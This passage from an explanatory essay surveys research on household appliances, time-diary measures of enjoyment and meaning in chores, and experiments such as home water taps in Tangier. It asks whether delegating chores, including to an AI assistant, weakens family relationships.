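The effect also depends on what the family could buy instead. In another model that Ramey describes, better household technology reduces paid work if home-made and bought goods are substitutes. Cowan's steam laundries are an example. A shirt washed at home is much the same as one washed at a laundry, so a good enough home washer could bring the job back into the house.

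Several economists had argued that appliances freed women to take paid work. Ramey finds little sign of this in the totals, since Americans' hours of paid work fell relative to their hours of housework between 1900 and 1960. Cowan writes that most women who took jobs did so because they needed the money, not because machines had left them with nothing to do. In her account, appliances let them do a day's housework on top of a job without ruining their health.

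In the model, families want the same things and only prices change. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that their wants changed as well. As Ramey explains it, Americans learned about germs, sanitation and nutrition in the same decades, roughly 1900 to 1950, that most of them got electricity, running water and appliances. Housewives became convinced that a clean house and nutritious meals would keep their families healthy, so they wanted more cleaning and better cooking just as machines made both easier.

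If Mokyr is right, some of the extra housework was a way of looking after people. A mother who scrubbed the kitchen because she had learned about germs was protecting her children. This makes the higher standards easier to defend, but it doesn't explain why the scrubbing fell to her and not to her husband.

Families without modern equipment seem to have spent about as many hours on housework as families with it, but achieved a lower standard of living. Ramey cites a 1943 study of small towns in Mississippi, in which black and white homemakers both averaged about 53 hours a week, although most of the black families had no water supply in the house. She also points to evidence that poorer families had dirtier homes and a more monotonous diet.

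Standards might rise in the same way for kin work. If an assistant can write a birthday card in seconds, people may expect cards from cousins who never used to send them, and the aunt who keeps the list of birthdays could save no time.

Households may also cut back on chores when they have something they would rather do. In *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, Bowden and Offer (1994) found that appliances did not shorten housework in the United States and Britain until television began to take up much of people's time at home.

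### Comparing homes with and without appliances

Most of this research compares decades and assumes that households had more machines in the later ones. *Appliances and their impact*, a 2004 article by Michael Bittman, James Rice and Judy Wajcman, uses more direct evidence from a 1997 Australian survey that recorded both how people spent their time and which appliances they owned. Women in households with an appliance rarely did less housework than women in households without it, and in some cases they did more.

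Jonathan Gershuny replied in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004) that the three researchers had mistaken differences between households for changes over time. A family with four children is more likely than a childless couple to buy a dishwasher, and it also has far more washing-up. The dishwasher may save the family an hour a day and still leave it with more to do than the couple. Gershuny complained that the researchers knew about this problem but made the mistake anyway. He added that many time-diary surveys since 1980 had recorded household equipment, so the Australian data were not as unusual as the researchers had claimed.

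His objection to the method is sound, but it undermines only the claim that appliances add to housework. To show that they reduce it, someone would have to know how much housework the same family would have done without the dishwasher.

The same problem affects the newest evidence. *Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt* (Assaad and Ragab, 2026) uses a 2023 survey that asked people to go through the previous day activity by activity. The sample included 12,979 married women aged 15 to 64. The paper compares women in homes with and without various appliances, adjusting for education, income, family composition and neighbourhood features.

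Only cookers were consistently associated with less household work. Women who had one did about 38 minutes a day less cooking, cleaning, shopping and other household work than women without one. Automatic washing machines were associated with no clear difference overall, but among women who worked outside the home, those who had one did about 26 minutes less. Women with microwaves did 15 minutes more than women without them. Assaad and Ragab suspect that unexpected results like this one arise because few households own the appliance, and they warn that none of their estimates show cause and effect.

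Even the result for cookers is doubtful. Households with a cooker spent about 23 minutes less on cleaning but only 7 minutes less on cooking, which is strange if the cooker itself saved the time. About 95% of the households owned one, so the few without may well have been unusual in other ways that created more work.

In the survey, a wife also did 20 to 26 minutes less work a day with each additional adult woman in the house, depending on that woman's age, and about 8 minutes more with each additional man aged 18 to 24. Assaad and Ragab presume that the women shared the work. If so, a sister-in-law gave a wife someone to talk to and saved her more time than any appliance surveyed, except perhaps the cooker.

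Studies that try to isolate the effect of appliances have had mixed results. Assaad and Ragab describe a rebate programme in China that led households to buy more appliances, after which women did less housework. They also report that Kirstin Munro used data from Brazil to repeat an earlier analysis, which had found that appliances raised married women's employment. She got similar results, including when she replaced washing machines with televisions, which do no housework. The original finding may therefore have reflected some other feature of places where more people owned washing machines and televisions. Randomised trials, such as one of piped water in Morocco, can largely avoid this problem.

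### Who stopped working alongside whom

For understanding relationships, the most useful part of this history is who was in the house while the work went on. At the beginning of the century, a comfortable housewife might have had a maid with her all day and a laundress on Mondays. Ramey notes that unmarried daughters and aunts often lived with a family and helped with the work. About 30% of girls aged 14 to 17 were neither at school nor in a job in those years, and Ramey assumes that they did 43 hours of housework a week. Their mothers had company for much of the day. Fifty years later, most such households no longer had a maid, and girls of that age were more likely to be at school.

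Machines were only part of the reason housewives lost the help of servants and daughters. Immigration laws reduced the supply of servants in the 1920s, and daughters left to get an education. The washing machine helped a housewife manage without them, but it also left her solely responsible for the laundry, which farm wives in the 1920s ranked near the bottom for enjoyment.

None of the research on housework hours tests whether families grew less close. Cowan, Vanek and Ramey did not measure affection or how often relatives talked, and their totals cannot show whether people did the work together. If a husband and wife each spend half an hour on the dishes, the total is one hour whether they work together or on different nights. Men's extra 13 hours a week might mean that more couples cook together, or that husbands cook while their wives are still at work.

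Some of the people who left were also not close to the housewife. A maid worked there because the family paid her, and she may have been glad to find another job.

Some evidence suggests that parents and children came to spend more time together. Gershuny (1997), in *Time for the family*, reported that the time parents spent looking after their children had doubled since 1961, and that mothers with full-time jobs in 1995 spent more time on it than mothers without jobs had in 1961. Time spent looking after a child is an imperfect measure of closeness, but a better one than time spent on laundry. The car ended the milkman's visits, but it may have helped too, because a parent and child have little to do except talk on the drive to hockey practice.

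Appliances also left much of the relational work with the person who ran them. Whoever did the laundry still had to notice that a boy was running out of clean shirts, or that he had stopped wearing the one his grandmother gave him. In Daminger's terms, the housewife still anticipated what people needed and monitored how things turned out. An AI assistant can take over some of that work too, so even proof that the washing machine did families no harm would offer only limited reassurance about an assistant that orders the father's groceries.

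Nursing the sick was probably the most relational household work that technology reduced in these years. In Invention & Technology, Cowan describes this work before vaccines and antibiotics, when it may have taken more of a housewife's time than anything else she did. A mother might sit up all night cooling a feverish child, and a case of pneumonia could mean six months in bed. The work depended on knowing one person well, and the child could see who was doing it and probably wouldn't have wanted anyone else. Modern medicine prevented many of these illnesses and shortened others to a few days. Cowan describes the change as a release from dread as well as from work. Probably no mother would want those nights back, even though they brought her closer to her child.

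## What do time diaries show about which chores people value and share?

Total hours of housework show little about whether people liked the work or had company while doing it. Researchers have added questions about both to time diaries, in which people record everything they did in a day.

### How a diary records a chore

The American Time Use Survey has collected diaries since 2003. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), an interviewer telephones one person aged 15 or over from each household in the sample and goes through the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The person lists each activity in order and says how long it lasted, where they were and who was with them. At home, only people in the same room count as being with them. If they did two things at once, the interviewer records the main one, or the first one they mention if they can't choose.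 About 6,100 people took part in 2025. None of the diaries cover 30 September to 11 November, because the federal government shutdown stopped the interviews.

In a time diary, people go through their day in order, which keeps the total within 24 hours. Ramey cites studies that instead asked people to estimate their weekly hours for each activity. Their totals ranged from 187 to 250 hours, although a week has only 168.

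The Sunday grocery call would be hard to record accurately in such a diary. The diary might list the daughter as alone, since her father isn't in the room. If she filled the online basket while they talked, the interviewer would record the call or the shopping, but not both.

### Process benefits and yesterday's feelings

In 1985 the economist F. Thomas Juster argued that people get satisfaction from activities themselves as well as from what the activities produce. He and his colleagues called the satisfaction from the activity itself a process benefit. *National Time Accounting* (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2009) repeats their example of painting a house. Whether someone likes painting affects their well-being separately from how pleased they are with the painted house. The job meets Reid's third-person criterion because the owner could hire a painter, but the painter couldn't enjoy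 the work on the owner's behalf.

Suppose that t is the time a person spends on one episode of the day, and v is the average process benefit per hour during that episode. The person's well-being for the day is then:

U = t₁v₁ + t₂v₂ + t₃v₃ + …

This sum assumes that the benefit of each activity doesn't depend on how long the person spends on the others. One activity can still affect another through what it produces, as cooking affects dinner.

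Juster measured process benefits by asking people to rate types of activity from 0 (disliked a great deal) to 10 (greatly enjoyed) and to ignore how important each activity was. Krueger and colleagues distrust such general ratings. People may rate looking after their children by how much they think they ought to enjoy it, or worry that a low score will make them seem bad parents. They are also unlikely to average their many past experiences correctly.

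Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced the Day Reconstruction Method in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). People divide the previous day into episodes and note what they were doing and with whom. They then rate from 0 to 6 how strongly they felt each of 12 emotions during each episode. The study surveyed 909 employed women in Texas.

Krueger and colleagues compared these diaries with general ratings from 252 other Texan women. Child care ranked second out of 13 activities in the general ratings but ninth in the diaries. Cooking ranked ninth in the ratings and eighth in the diaries, and housework ranked twelfth in the ratings and tenth in the diaries. They also cite a 1986 survey of British married couples, in which people's general ratings of cooking explained only 10% of the variation in how much they reported enjoying it in their diaries. This suggests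 that people who say they hate cooking may still enjoy it on a particular day.

### Ratings for common chores

Krueger and colleagues adapted the method for a telephone survey of 3,982 Americans in 2006. Each person rated six feelings from 0 to 6 for three randomly chosen quarter-hours of the previous day. The researchers counted a quarter-hour as unpleasant if the person rated stress, sadness or pain higher than happiness.

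The American Time Use Survey included similar questions in its well-being module, which it ran in 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2021. In *Positively Experiencing Daily Life*, Robinson (2014) analysed answers that more than 12,000 people gave between 2010 and 2012. He subtracted the average sadness rating from the average happiness rating, so scores could range from –6 to 6.

| Activity | Happiness, 2006 (0 to 6) | Unpleasant time, 2006 | Happy minus sad, 2010–12, men | Happy minus sad, 2010–12, women |
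|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child care | 4.63 | 15.6% | Play and reading 5.4; physical care 4.4 | Play and reading 5.0; physical care 4.2 |
| Preparing food | 4.02 (with clearing up) | 19.0% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Shopping | 4.11 | 16.9% | Groceries 3.1; other shopping 3.4 | Groceries 3.2; other shopping 3.4 |
| Housework | 3.55 | 24.0% | Cleaning 3.0; laundry 2.5 | Cleaning 3.3; laundry 3.0 |
| Phone calls | 4.47 | 23.5% | 3.3 | 3.5 |
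| Caring for adults | 3.54 | 33.8% | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| All activities | 4.13 | 18.6% | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Cleaning and laundry score below average in both surveys. Krueger and colleagues compared each person's housework with the rest of that person's day and found that housework was still unpleasant about 26% of the time, so the low scores aren't simply due to unhappier people doing more of these chores. If only process benefits are counted, people lose least by giving away cleaning and laundry.

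The scores for looking after adults are much less reliable. They rest on 67 episodes in the 2006 survey and 86 in Robinson's data, and people were happier than usual while doing it in one survey but unhappier in the other. This difference could come from how the surveys sorted activities, or from chance. Robinson also lists care of the sick separately, with the lowest score of any activity.

In 2006 people were happier and more interested on the phone than on average, but also sadder and more stressed, which is an unusual pattern. Krueger and colleagues don't report what the calls were about. A daughter who calls and learns that her father has fallen may well be upset by the call and still glad that she rang.

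Older surveys put cooking higher. In the 1920s, 55% of farm wives said they enjoyed cooking most and 13% said child care, according to Ramey, with laundry and cleaning at the bottom. Americans still rated cooking above child care in 1985. Child care comes first in the newer figures, but this may not mean that parents' feelings have changed. The farm wives were naming a favourite, which is different from rating a particular evening, and the Texan results show how much child care's rank can depend on the question. Laundry and cleaning have ranked low much more consistently.

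### Chores that are rewarding but not much fun

Feelings may be too narrow a measure of what people get from an activity. White and Dolan argue in *Accounting for the richness of daily activities* (2009) that time with children can serve a purpose or connect people without being especially pleasant. They therefore extended the Day Reconstruction Method to measure thoughts as well as feelings. Participants rated how they felt during each episode, which gave a pleasure score, and whether they thought it was worthwhile or meaningful, which gave a reward score.

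*Maybe having kids is a good idea after all* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a study in which 625 people each reported about ten episodes from their day in an online questionnaire. Time with children ranked around the middle of 18 activities for pleasure, far below watching television. It ranked near the top for reward, just behind paid work, which participants had not found pleasurable. Commuting scored badly on both.

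People's answers about reward may reflect what they feel they should say. A parent who feels obliged to say she enjoys her children might feel even more obliged to call time with them meaningful. White and Dolan reduced this risk by asking about particular episodes from the day before, but people may still answer a question about what is worthwhile with their general opinion.

Meaning seems to differ from happiness. The well-being module included a question about how meaningful each activity was, but Robinson left it out of his analysis because the answers were only weakly related to most of the other ratings. FlowingData's *Where We Find Meaning in the Everyday* ranks 33 categories of activity by how meaningful people found them in the 2021 module. Two childcare categories came first and third, and helping adults from other households came fourth. Phone calls were eleventh, preparing food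 and clearing up fifteenth, shopping sixteenth and housework twenty-fifth. Relaxing was second from the bottom.

The daughter's Sunday order could reasonably count as shopping or as helping an adult from another household, which rank twelve places apart. She might give it a middling score if she saw it as shopping and a high one if she saw it as looking after her father.

### Company during chores and meals

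Time is usually more pleasant with other people, but it depends on who they are. In the 2006 survey, 21.9% of women's time alone was unpleasant, compared with 15.3% of their time with a spouse and 27.1% of their time with their parents. For men, only 7.2% of time with parents was unpleasant. Krueger and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap for time with children, at 17.7% for women and 10.2% for men. Women spent more of their time with children on child care and chores, while men spent more of it watching television and travelling, which partly explains the gap. Sizeable differences remained when the researchers compared men and women doing the same things.

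These figures should make a designer cautious about assuming that a daughter would be happier if she saw more of her father. But the figures don't show that she would be better off not seeing him, since people may visit their parents most when something is wrong.

*Child Care Time, Parents' Well-Being, and Gender* (Roeters and Gracia, 2016) analysed 1,699 parents' answers to the 2010 module. Parents tended to find child care more meaningful and less stressful when their spouse was present, although the association was moderate. They also found interactive care more meaningful and less stressful than routine care.

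Household work makes up a fair part of the time that parents spend around their children. In 2025, adults living with a child under 13 had a child in their care for 5.1 hours a day while mainly doing something other than child care. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they spent 1.2 of those hours, nearly a quarter, on household activities and 1.9 on leisure. This is only a rough measure of shared time, because a father cooking dinner while his son plays upstairs has the boy in his care, but the two may not talk. To calculate a share for couples, researchers would need to use the survey's data files to add up the time spent on chores with a partner in the room.

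Americans are spending less time with other people overall. Time spent mainly on socialising fell from 41 minutes a day in 2015 to 35 in 2025. Sherwood News' *Americans are spending more time at home alone* reports that, excluding sleep and grooming, people spent nearly seven hours a day alone in 2024, up from 5.8 in 2010.

The best evidence on whether people have company during household activities is about meals. In *Sharing meals with others*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, De Neve, Dugan and colleagues (2025) used American time diaries to measure how many adults had eaten every meal of the previous day alone. In 2023, 26% had, 53% more than in 2003. The growth of one-person households explains only 15–20% of the rise. Among people who live with others, the proportion rose from 12% to 18%. Most of the rise happened before people could use AI assistants to plan dinner.

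People who share meals also tend to be happier. Americans who had eaten alone all day rated their lives about half a point lower on a 0-to-10 scale than those who had shared a meal. The chapter also draws on a Gallup survey of more than 150,000 people in 142 countries and territories. The Ajinomoto Group funded the survey's questions on meals. In that survey, the link between shared meals and well-being remained after the researchers adjusted for income, employment, household size and other differences. People who ate with others more often also enjoyed cooking more.

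De Neve and colleagues say they can't tell whether shared meals make people happier or happier people share more meals. The figures also don't show whether it matters who cooked, which someone deciding which chores to delegate would want to know. A family that eats a takeaway together counts as sharing a meal, as does one that eats the stir-fry Mrs Wynn devised for her husband.

### What the diaries leave out

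Time diaries mostly miss the conversation that goes with a chore. Apart from care of children under 13, the American survey records nothing people do alongside their main activity. If a couple do the dishes together, a researcher can see that they were in the same room for twenty minutes, but not whether they talked. The survey's coders also classify cooking as a household activity even when the cook says it was for a particular member of the household. Coding therefore removes much of what DeVault and Miller found in kitchens and supermarkets.

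Average ratings hide large differences between people. FlowingData's *Mixed Feelings of Happiness and Meaning* charts the full range of scores for 150 common activities, and the scores for housework and chores vary widely. An average of 3 could come from a group who are all lukewarm about cleaning, or from one where half love it and half hate it. An assistant that took cleaning away from everyone would suit the first group better than the second.

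People can also like the same chore for different reasons. *What Type of Housework Happiness Do You Prefer?*, a Taiwanese survey of about 1,250 people, looked at what made them happy about housework. Just over half (51.7%) were happy when they thought of it as a leisure activity. More than a quarter gave an answer that involved their family: 12.6% were happy when it lightened their spouse's load, 9.9% when it brought the family together and 5.3% when the family thanked or praised them. An enjoyment rating would not distinguish a man who likes ironing from one who likes sparing his wife the ironing. The difference matters because only the second man would still be content if a machine did it.

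The larger difficulty is that a diary covers one day in one person's life. If the daughter watches television instead of spending half an hour on a call with her father, the average happiness ratings from 2006 imply that she loses 0.5 × (4.47 – 3.91), or 0.28 points on Juster's sum. If she spends the half-hour with a friend, rated 4.74, she gains 0.14. Neither calculation includes the effect on her father's Sunday, and the survey would not interview him about the same call.

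In the framework that Juster and his colleagues developed, an activity can build up a stock that makes other activities more or less enjoyable later, and a relationship could be such a stock. Years of dull Sunday calls might be why a father and daughter are at ease with each other at Christmas, or why he tells her when he is ill. But the diaries would record the dull calls and the pleasant Christmas as separate days in the lives of different people. To find out whether the calls led to the pleasant Christmas, researchers would have to follow the same families for years and question the fathers as well as the daughters.

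## Before AI, did taking a chore away weaken relationships?

One way to test whether a chore holds people together is to relieve some randomly chosen households of it and see how they then get on with other people. This is quicker than following the same families for years, but few researchers have done it. The most informative trial took place in Morocco, where the chore was fetching water.

### Fetching water in Tangier

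Connecting a home tap in Tangier cost about $540 to $1,340 in 2007, and 845 low-income households went without one because they couldn't afford the fee. Just under 60% of them relied on free public taps, and most of the others got water from a neighbour. Households that carried containers home from a public tap spent about 7.2 hours a week doing so. In *Happiness on Tap*, Devoto, Duflo and colleagues (2012) expected a home tap to save this time, but saw that it could also take away much of women's chance to socialise if they seldom left the house except to fetch water.

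The local water company offered interest-free loans to cover the fee. The researchers randomly chose 434 of the households, explained the loan to them at home and handled most of the paperwork. The other 411 could also apply, but had to find out about the loan and complete the procedure themselves. Six months later, 69% of the households that had received help had a tap, compared with 10% of the rest. The water came from the same network as before, and illness did not decline. Any change in people's lives therefore came from having water in the house rather than from better health.

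Comparing the two groups gives the effect of the offer. This understates the effect of a tap, because nearly a third of the households that received the offer did not take it up. To estimate what the tap itself did, the researchers in essence divided the effect of the offer by the difference in how many households had taps, which was about 60 percentage points. For example, the offer reduced the share of households with family conflict over water by 11 points, so:

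effect of a tap = –11 ÷ 0.60 ≈ –18 points

This calculation assumes that the offer changed people's lives only by getting them a tap.

| Outcome | Households without the offer | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect of a tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent fetching water, past 3 days | 82 | –67 | –111 |
| Minutes socialising while fetching water, past 3 days | 4.1 | –3.2 | –5.3 |
| Conflict within the family over water | 16% | –11 points | –18 points |
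| Conflict with neighbours over water | 12% | –8 points | –13 points |
| Had family, friends or neighbours to visit at least twice in the past week | 19% | +7 points | +12 points |
| Visited family, friends or neighbours at least twice in the past week | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| Watched television every day | 43% | +6 points | +10 points |

Some of the estimates in the last column are larger than the baseline average. They are imprecise and apply only to households that got a tap because of the offer. Those households may have fetched more water and quarrelled more than most.

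The fall in conflict is the most convincing result. Families had argued about whose turn it was to fetch water and who could use it, and neighbours about access to taps and shared bills. Among households that got a tap, these disputes almost disappeared. Disputes with neighbours about property, which a tap should not affect, did not change.

The evidence that people socialised more is weaker. Respondents with the offer were more likely to say they had gained time over the past year to see family and friends. They also had more visitors, but did not visit others more often. Time spent on eight leisure activities, including television, prayer, phone calls and visits, rose by about 13%.

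But about a fifth of the households already had running water at the start, through an informal pipe from a neighbour, and most of the extra visitors came to these homes. The share with frequent visitors rose by about 22 percentage points in this group. It rose by 3 points among the other households, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 11. Families with a neighbour's pipe had no walk to give up, so saved time probably doesn't explain their extra visitors. The trial offers good evidence that people who did stop walking to the tap didn't lose much company at home, but not that they gained any.

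The households may have had little social contact to lose. At the start of the trial, households that carried containers from a public tap reported only six to eight minutes of social activity a week while fetching water, out of more than seven hours. That figure could be too low, since people may not count a few words in a queue as social activity. Men also made about as many of the trips as women did, so the walk was not particularly a women's outing. The result might have been different in a place where only women fetched water and they rarely went out otherwise.

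Most people seem to have been pleased with their taps. Among households without the offer, 24% of respondents said their life had improved over the past year, and the offer raised this by 27 points. It also raised the share who rated their satisfaction with life at 5 or more out of 10 by 6 points, from 69%. It did not clearly change how often people felt sad, worried or satisfied. The average water bill nearly doubled, but two years later the company had not disconnected anyone. Devoto and colleagues estimate that families paid about 12 dirhams for each hour they saved, when the minimum wage was 9.6 dirhams an hour. They take this as a sign that families valued the taps for more than the time saved, and fewer arguments may have been one of the other benefits.

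The researchers carried out the final survey about five months after the taps went in, usually interviewing the woman who ran the household. They recorded visits and quarrels but did not ask how close she felt to any particular neighbour, or ask the people who still used the public tap whether they missed her. The water company's owner, Veolia, paid for the research, though Devoto and colleagues report that it had no say in the design or the results.

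### Paying to get rid of chores

In richer countries, people more often escape a chore by paying someone else to do it. Ashley Whillans and colleagues reported in *Buying time promotes happiness* (2017) that people who spend money on time-saving services are more satisfied with their lives. To test for cause and effect, they ran a field experiment in which 60 working adults in Vancouver received $40 on each of two consecutive weekends, to spend once on something that saved time and once on a material good such as clothes or books. People were in a better mood and less stressed after the time-saving purchase. In her thesis, *Exchanging cents for seconds*, Whillans attributes the benefit partly to feeling less pressed for time, and adds that guilt can undermine it.

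The experiment measured how people felt at the end of a single day, not how they got on with anyone else. The larger surveys suggest that any lasting benefit is small. Lok and Dunn (2022), in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, analysed answers from 15,545 Americans who had applied for a loan, most of whom lived from one pay cheque to the next. Those who paid to save time were happier than those who didn't by a tenth of a standard deviation. People who had given to charity in the past month were happier than those who hadn't by about twice that much. Neither difference shows cause and effect, but spending on other people may do at least as much for happiness as spending on free time.

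A larger experiment, *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* (Whillans and West, 2022), did measure relationships. It followed 1,070 working mothers in Kibera, an informal settlement in Nairobi, for six weeks. For three of those weeks, one group received vouchers for ready-made meals or laundry, a second received cash of the same value, and a third received neither. Women with vouchers reported a large drop in their burden of unpaid work, but their relationships improved no more than the other women's. Conflict fell in all three groups, from an average score of 0.94 to 0.58, and the data were 36 times more likely if the type of help made no difference than if it did.

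It is hard to say why conflict fell even among women who received no aid. Whillans and West point out that the researchers paid everyone for answering surveys, which raised the incomes of women in the third group by 14%, and that regular contact with field staff could itself have helped. Because all the groups had these payments and this contact, the vouchers are still a fair test of whether losing some cooking and laundry changes how much women quarrel with their families. Over three weeks, the researchers detected no effect in either direction.

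### What couples do with the time

Whillans, Pow and Gladstone (2025) studied couples in *Buying (Quality) Time Predicts Relationship Satisfaction*. According to Simply Psychology's article of the same name, they ran seven studies, the largest of which used 11 years of survey data from 33,456 people in Britain. When people began to spend more on saving time, they tended to be more satisfied with their relationship later. In another study, 71 people in dual-income couples kept a diary for six weeks and were happier with their partner on days when they made a time-saving purchase.

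The link was strongest when the couple spent the saved time together, when they had decided on the purchase jointly, and when they were under stress. People who bought time also brooded less about chores and had more constructive conversations about them. In an interview for The Star's *Couples who spend money in trade of time will end up happier* (2026), Whillans advised couples to be deliberate about how they use the saved time, since outsourcing chores is not enough by itself.

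This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of studies, and the effects were generally small. Couples who agree to hire a cleaner and then spend Saturday together probably got on well already. The two experiments, with about 1,000 participants in total, randomly assigned people to recall either a time-saving or a material purchase and then rate their relationship. Nobody was given a cleaner, and fond memories of the weekend could have influenced the ratings.

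### Sharing the dishes

Research by the sociologist Daniel Carlson seems to point the other way: couples who share more chores have better relationships. Carlson counts a chore as shared when both partners do it equally, so a couple can split housework evenly and still share none of it, for instance if he always cooks and she always cleans. His research summary for the Council on Contemporary Families, *Mine and Yours, or Ours*, reports that among couples who split the total roughly evenly, 20 to 30% share no task or only one, while more than 40% share all or nearly all of them. In recent cohorts, the number of shared tasks seems to matter at least as much for both partners' relationship quality as the overall split. Time magazine reports that couples who shared at least three chores were more satisfied than those who shared none.

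Some chores may matter more than others. *Stalled for Whom?* (Carlson, 2018) examined particular tasks individually, and Carlson singled out dishwashing in *Study*, a WPR radio item about the research. Couples who shared the dishes fought less, thought less about breaking up and were the most satisfied with their relationship.

Time spent together is unlikely to fully explain the benefit of sharing chores, because Carlson's measure counts partners who take turns with the dishes as sharing them, even if they never do them together. If doing the dishes side by side does bring couples closer, a dishwasher might push them apart. But sharing a chore may instead help by showing each partner how tiresome it is, or by stopping either of them from feeling used. Another study by Carlson's team, described in the University of Utah's *Women’s communication shapes division of labor in household*, found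 that communication between partners was the most important link between how they divide housework and how satisfied they are.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Carlson used national surveys, not an experiment, and partners who like each other may be readier to share an unpleasant job. Still, if the fairness explanation is right and resentment over the dishes is what harms a couple, handing the dishes to a machine could help them as much as sharing them. It would help less if one partner still had to do everything that the machine couldn't.

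### Family dinners

Teenagers who often eat dinner with their parents tend to be better off in several ways. *Family Mealtimes*, a review of earlier reviews, found fairly consistent links between frequent family meals and better mental health, including less depression and higher self-esteem. The links with tobacco and alcohol use were less consistent. On this evidence, dinner looks like a chore every family should keep.

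Musick and Meier (2012), in *Assessing Causality and Persistence in Associations Between Family Dinners and Adolescent Wellbeing*, tested whether family dinners themselves improve adolescents' well-being. They used a US survey of nearly 18,000 adolescents that asked about depressive symptoms, drug and alcohol use, and delinquency. Families who regularly ate together tended to have more time and money, a mother without a paid job, and better relationships in general (MinnPost, 2012). Once Musick and Meier accounted for such differences, most of the association between dinners and well-being disappeared.

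The researchers then compared the same teenagers at two points in time to see whether those whose family dinners became more or less frequent also changed in other ways. This removes the influence of anything about a family that stays constant. The link with depressive symptoms held up best. When the researchers followed the teenagers into adulthood, they found no lasting benefit from the dinners beyond what the teenagers had gained at the time.

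Controlling for how well parents and children get on may go too far, because if dinners help them get on, the adjustment removes part of the dinners' effect. A dinner could also matter to a parent, or to how a family remembers itself, without making a teenager less likely to drink. But Musick and Meier's results count against the idea that a family falls apart when it stops eating together. Families with good relationships and time for one another may well find another hour to talk, and eating together doesn't guarantee conversation in families without them. *Family Mealtimes* also reports that an unpleasant mood at meals was associated with more disordered eating.

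### The first families online

The best-known warning that a household technology would isolate people came from *Internet Paradox* (1998). Robert Kraut and colleagues gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection, and followed 169 people in 73 households through their first one to two years online. People who used the internet more talked less with their family at home, had fewer people in their social circles over time, and became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people used the internet largely to communicate. The study had no comparison group without access, so the result is based on differences between heavier and lighter users.

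Four years later, the same team reported in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) that the harm had largely faded among the 208 original participants they could follow up. Among another 406 people, who had recently bought a computer or a television, using the internet generally went with more communication, more social involvement and greater well-being. One likely reason is that by 1999 many more people could email their friends and relatives, whereas those who went online in 1995 mostly met strangers there.

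Extraverts and people with plenty of social support did better the more they used the internet, while introverts and people with little support did worse. A designer who checked only the average would have missed the second group.

The internet of the 1990s took up people's time, whereas an assistant that shops for someone saves them time. The follow-up is therefore reassuring about a different kind of social displacement. But it shows that a loss measured in the first year or two may not last, which is a reason for caution about early findings on AI.

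### When losing a chore does harm

There are only a few of these studies, they differ in almost every way, and nobody has deliberately varied the circumstances in which people give up a chore. Comparing them still suggests what to look for.

Taking away a chore that causes quarrels usually helps. Fetching water is the clearest example, because the arguments stopped when people got a tap. Couples would probably also benefit from spending less time brooding about housework. How much someone dislikes a chore seems to be a poorer guide to whether losing it will help. In Kibera, the women who most disliked cooking and laundry did not benefit more from the vouchers than the other women did.

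Whether people spend the time they save together also seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. The couples in Whillans and colleagues' research benefited most from time they spent together, but in Kibera, extra socialising did not explain who benefited. More free time also does not necessarily mean more time with others. In Cowan's history, the hours that machines might have saved went into cleaner shirts and more driving, and in Tangier, people spent some of the time they saved watching television.

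For the Sunday call, the most relevant condition is whether people have another occasion to meet. A couple who buy a dishwasher still live in the same house, and a woman in Tangier who stops going to the public tap still lives next door to her neighbours. None of these experiments removed the main reason two people living apart had to speak to each other. The results are reassuring for a couple who let an assistant order their groceries, but much less so for the father, who lives alone and may have no other regular caller.

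For the same reason, it is worth estimating how much of a chore is social contact before giving it up. Seven hours of fetching water included a few minutes of recorded social activity. The Sunday call is roughly the reverse, with a few minutes of shopping in a long conversation. If the daughter delegates the order, she saves little time and may lose most of the contact, unless she rings anyway. Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which paid people to give up AI assistants, comes closer to testing this kind of loss because it concerns small practical questions that people might otherwise have asked each other.

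## Does it matter who did a task if the result is the same?

Suppose the daughter and her father text each other on Sundays instead of talking, and she has the assistant write her texts as well as handle the groceries. He gets the right food and a warm message in her style, which she skims before it goes out. He can't tell that she no longer writes to him herself. Philosophers have given several reasons why this could still be worse for one or both of them, and some of those reasons apply to the food too.

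### The hearth and central heating

Albert Borgmann, an American philosopher of technology, compared a wood stove with central heating in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984). The stove warmed the house and gave the family a place to gather and a set of jobs. In Borgmann's description, the mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood. Central heating supplies the same warmth, but the family only has to set the thermostat.

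Borgmann calls the warmth a commodity and the boiler and pipes machinery. A device, in his sense, keeps the machinery out of sight, so people can enjoy the commodity without skill, effort or one another's help. He contrasts devices with focal things, such as the hearth, which people can enjoy only by taking part in the practice around them. He argues that the work a focal thing requires connects people to each other and to their surroundings, and that a device removes that work. Each new device therefore weakens these connections unless people maintain them elsewhere. He recommends protecting a few focal practices, such as cooking a proper meal and eating it together, rather than removing the boiler.

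The first premise is the doubtful one. Families may have gathered round the stove mainly because the other rooms were cold, and a father chopping wood alone in the yard isn't with his family. Shared necessity can also cause resentment, as fetching water did in Tangier.

Borgmann's argument applies easily to grocery shopping because it doesn't depend on words, feelings or deception. But it implies that a family loses most of the connection before it starts using AI. If the daughter used to take her father round the shop, switching to online orders was a bigger change than letting an AI place them.

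### What a carer learns

In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), the philosopher Shannon Vallor asks how robots that look after elderly people would affect those who would otherwise do it. Others had mostly asked whether the people receiving such care would be lonely or deceived.

Vallor draws on Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that some goods are internal to a practice, so a person can get them only by taking part. A chess player could make money in other ways, but can learn to think like a chess player only by playing. She argues that looking after someone develops empathy and a sense of reciprocity, because carers have to notice what another person needs and come to see that everyone depends on others at some time. If a machine takes over, carers lose the chance to learn this.

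An exhausted carer may learn resentment instead. Vallor accepts that caring can overwhelm people and that machines could help them keep doing it well. People can also learn empathy in other ways, and the father might not like to think that his daughter keeps in touch to improve her own character.

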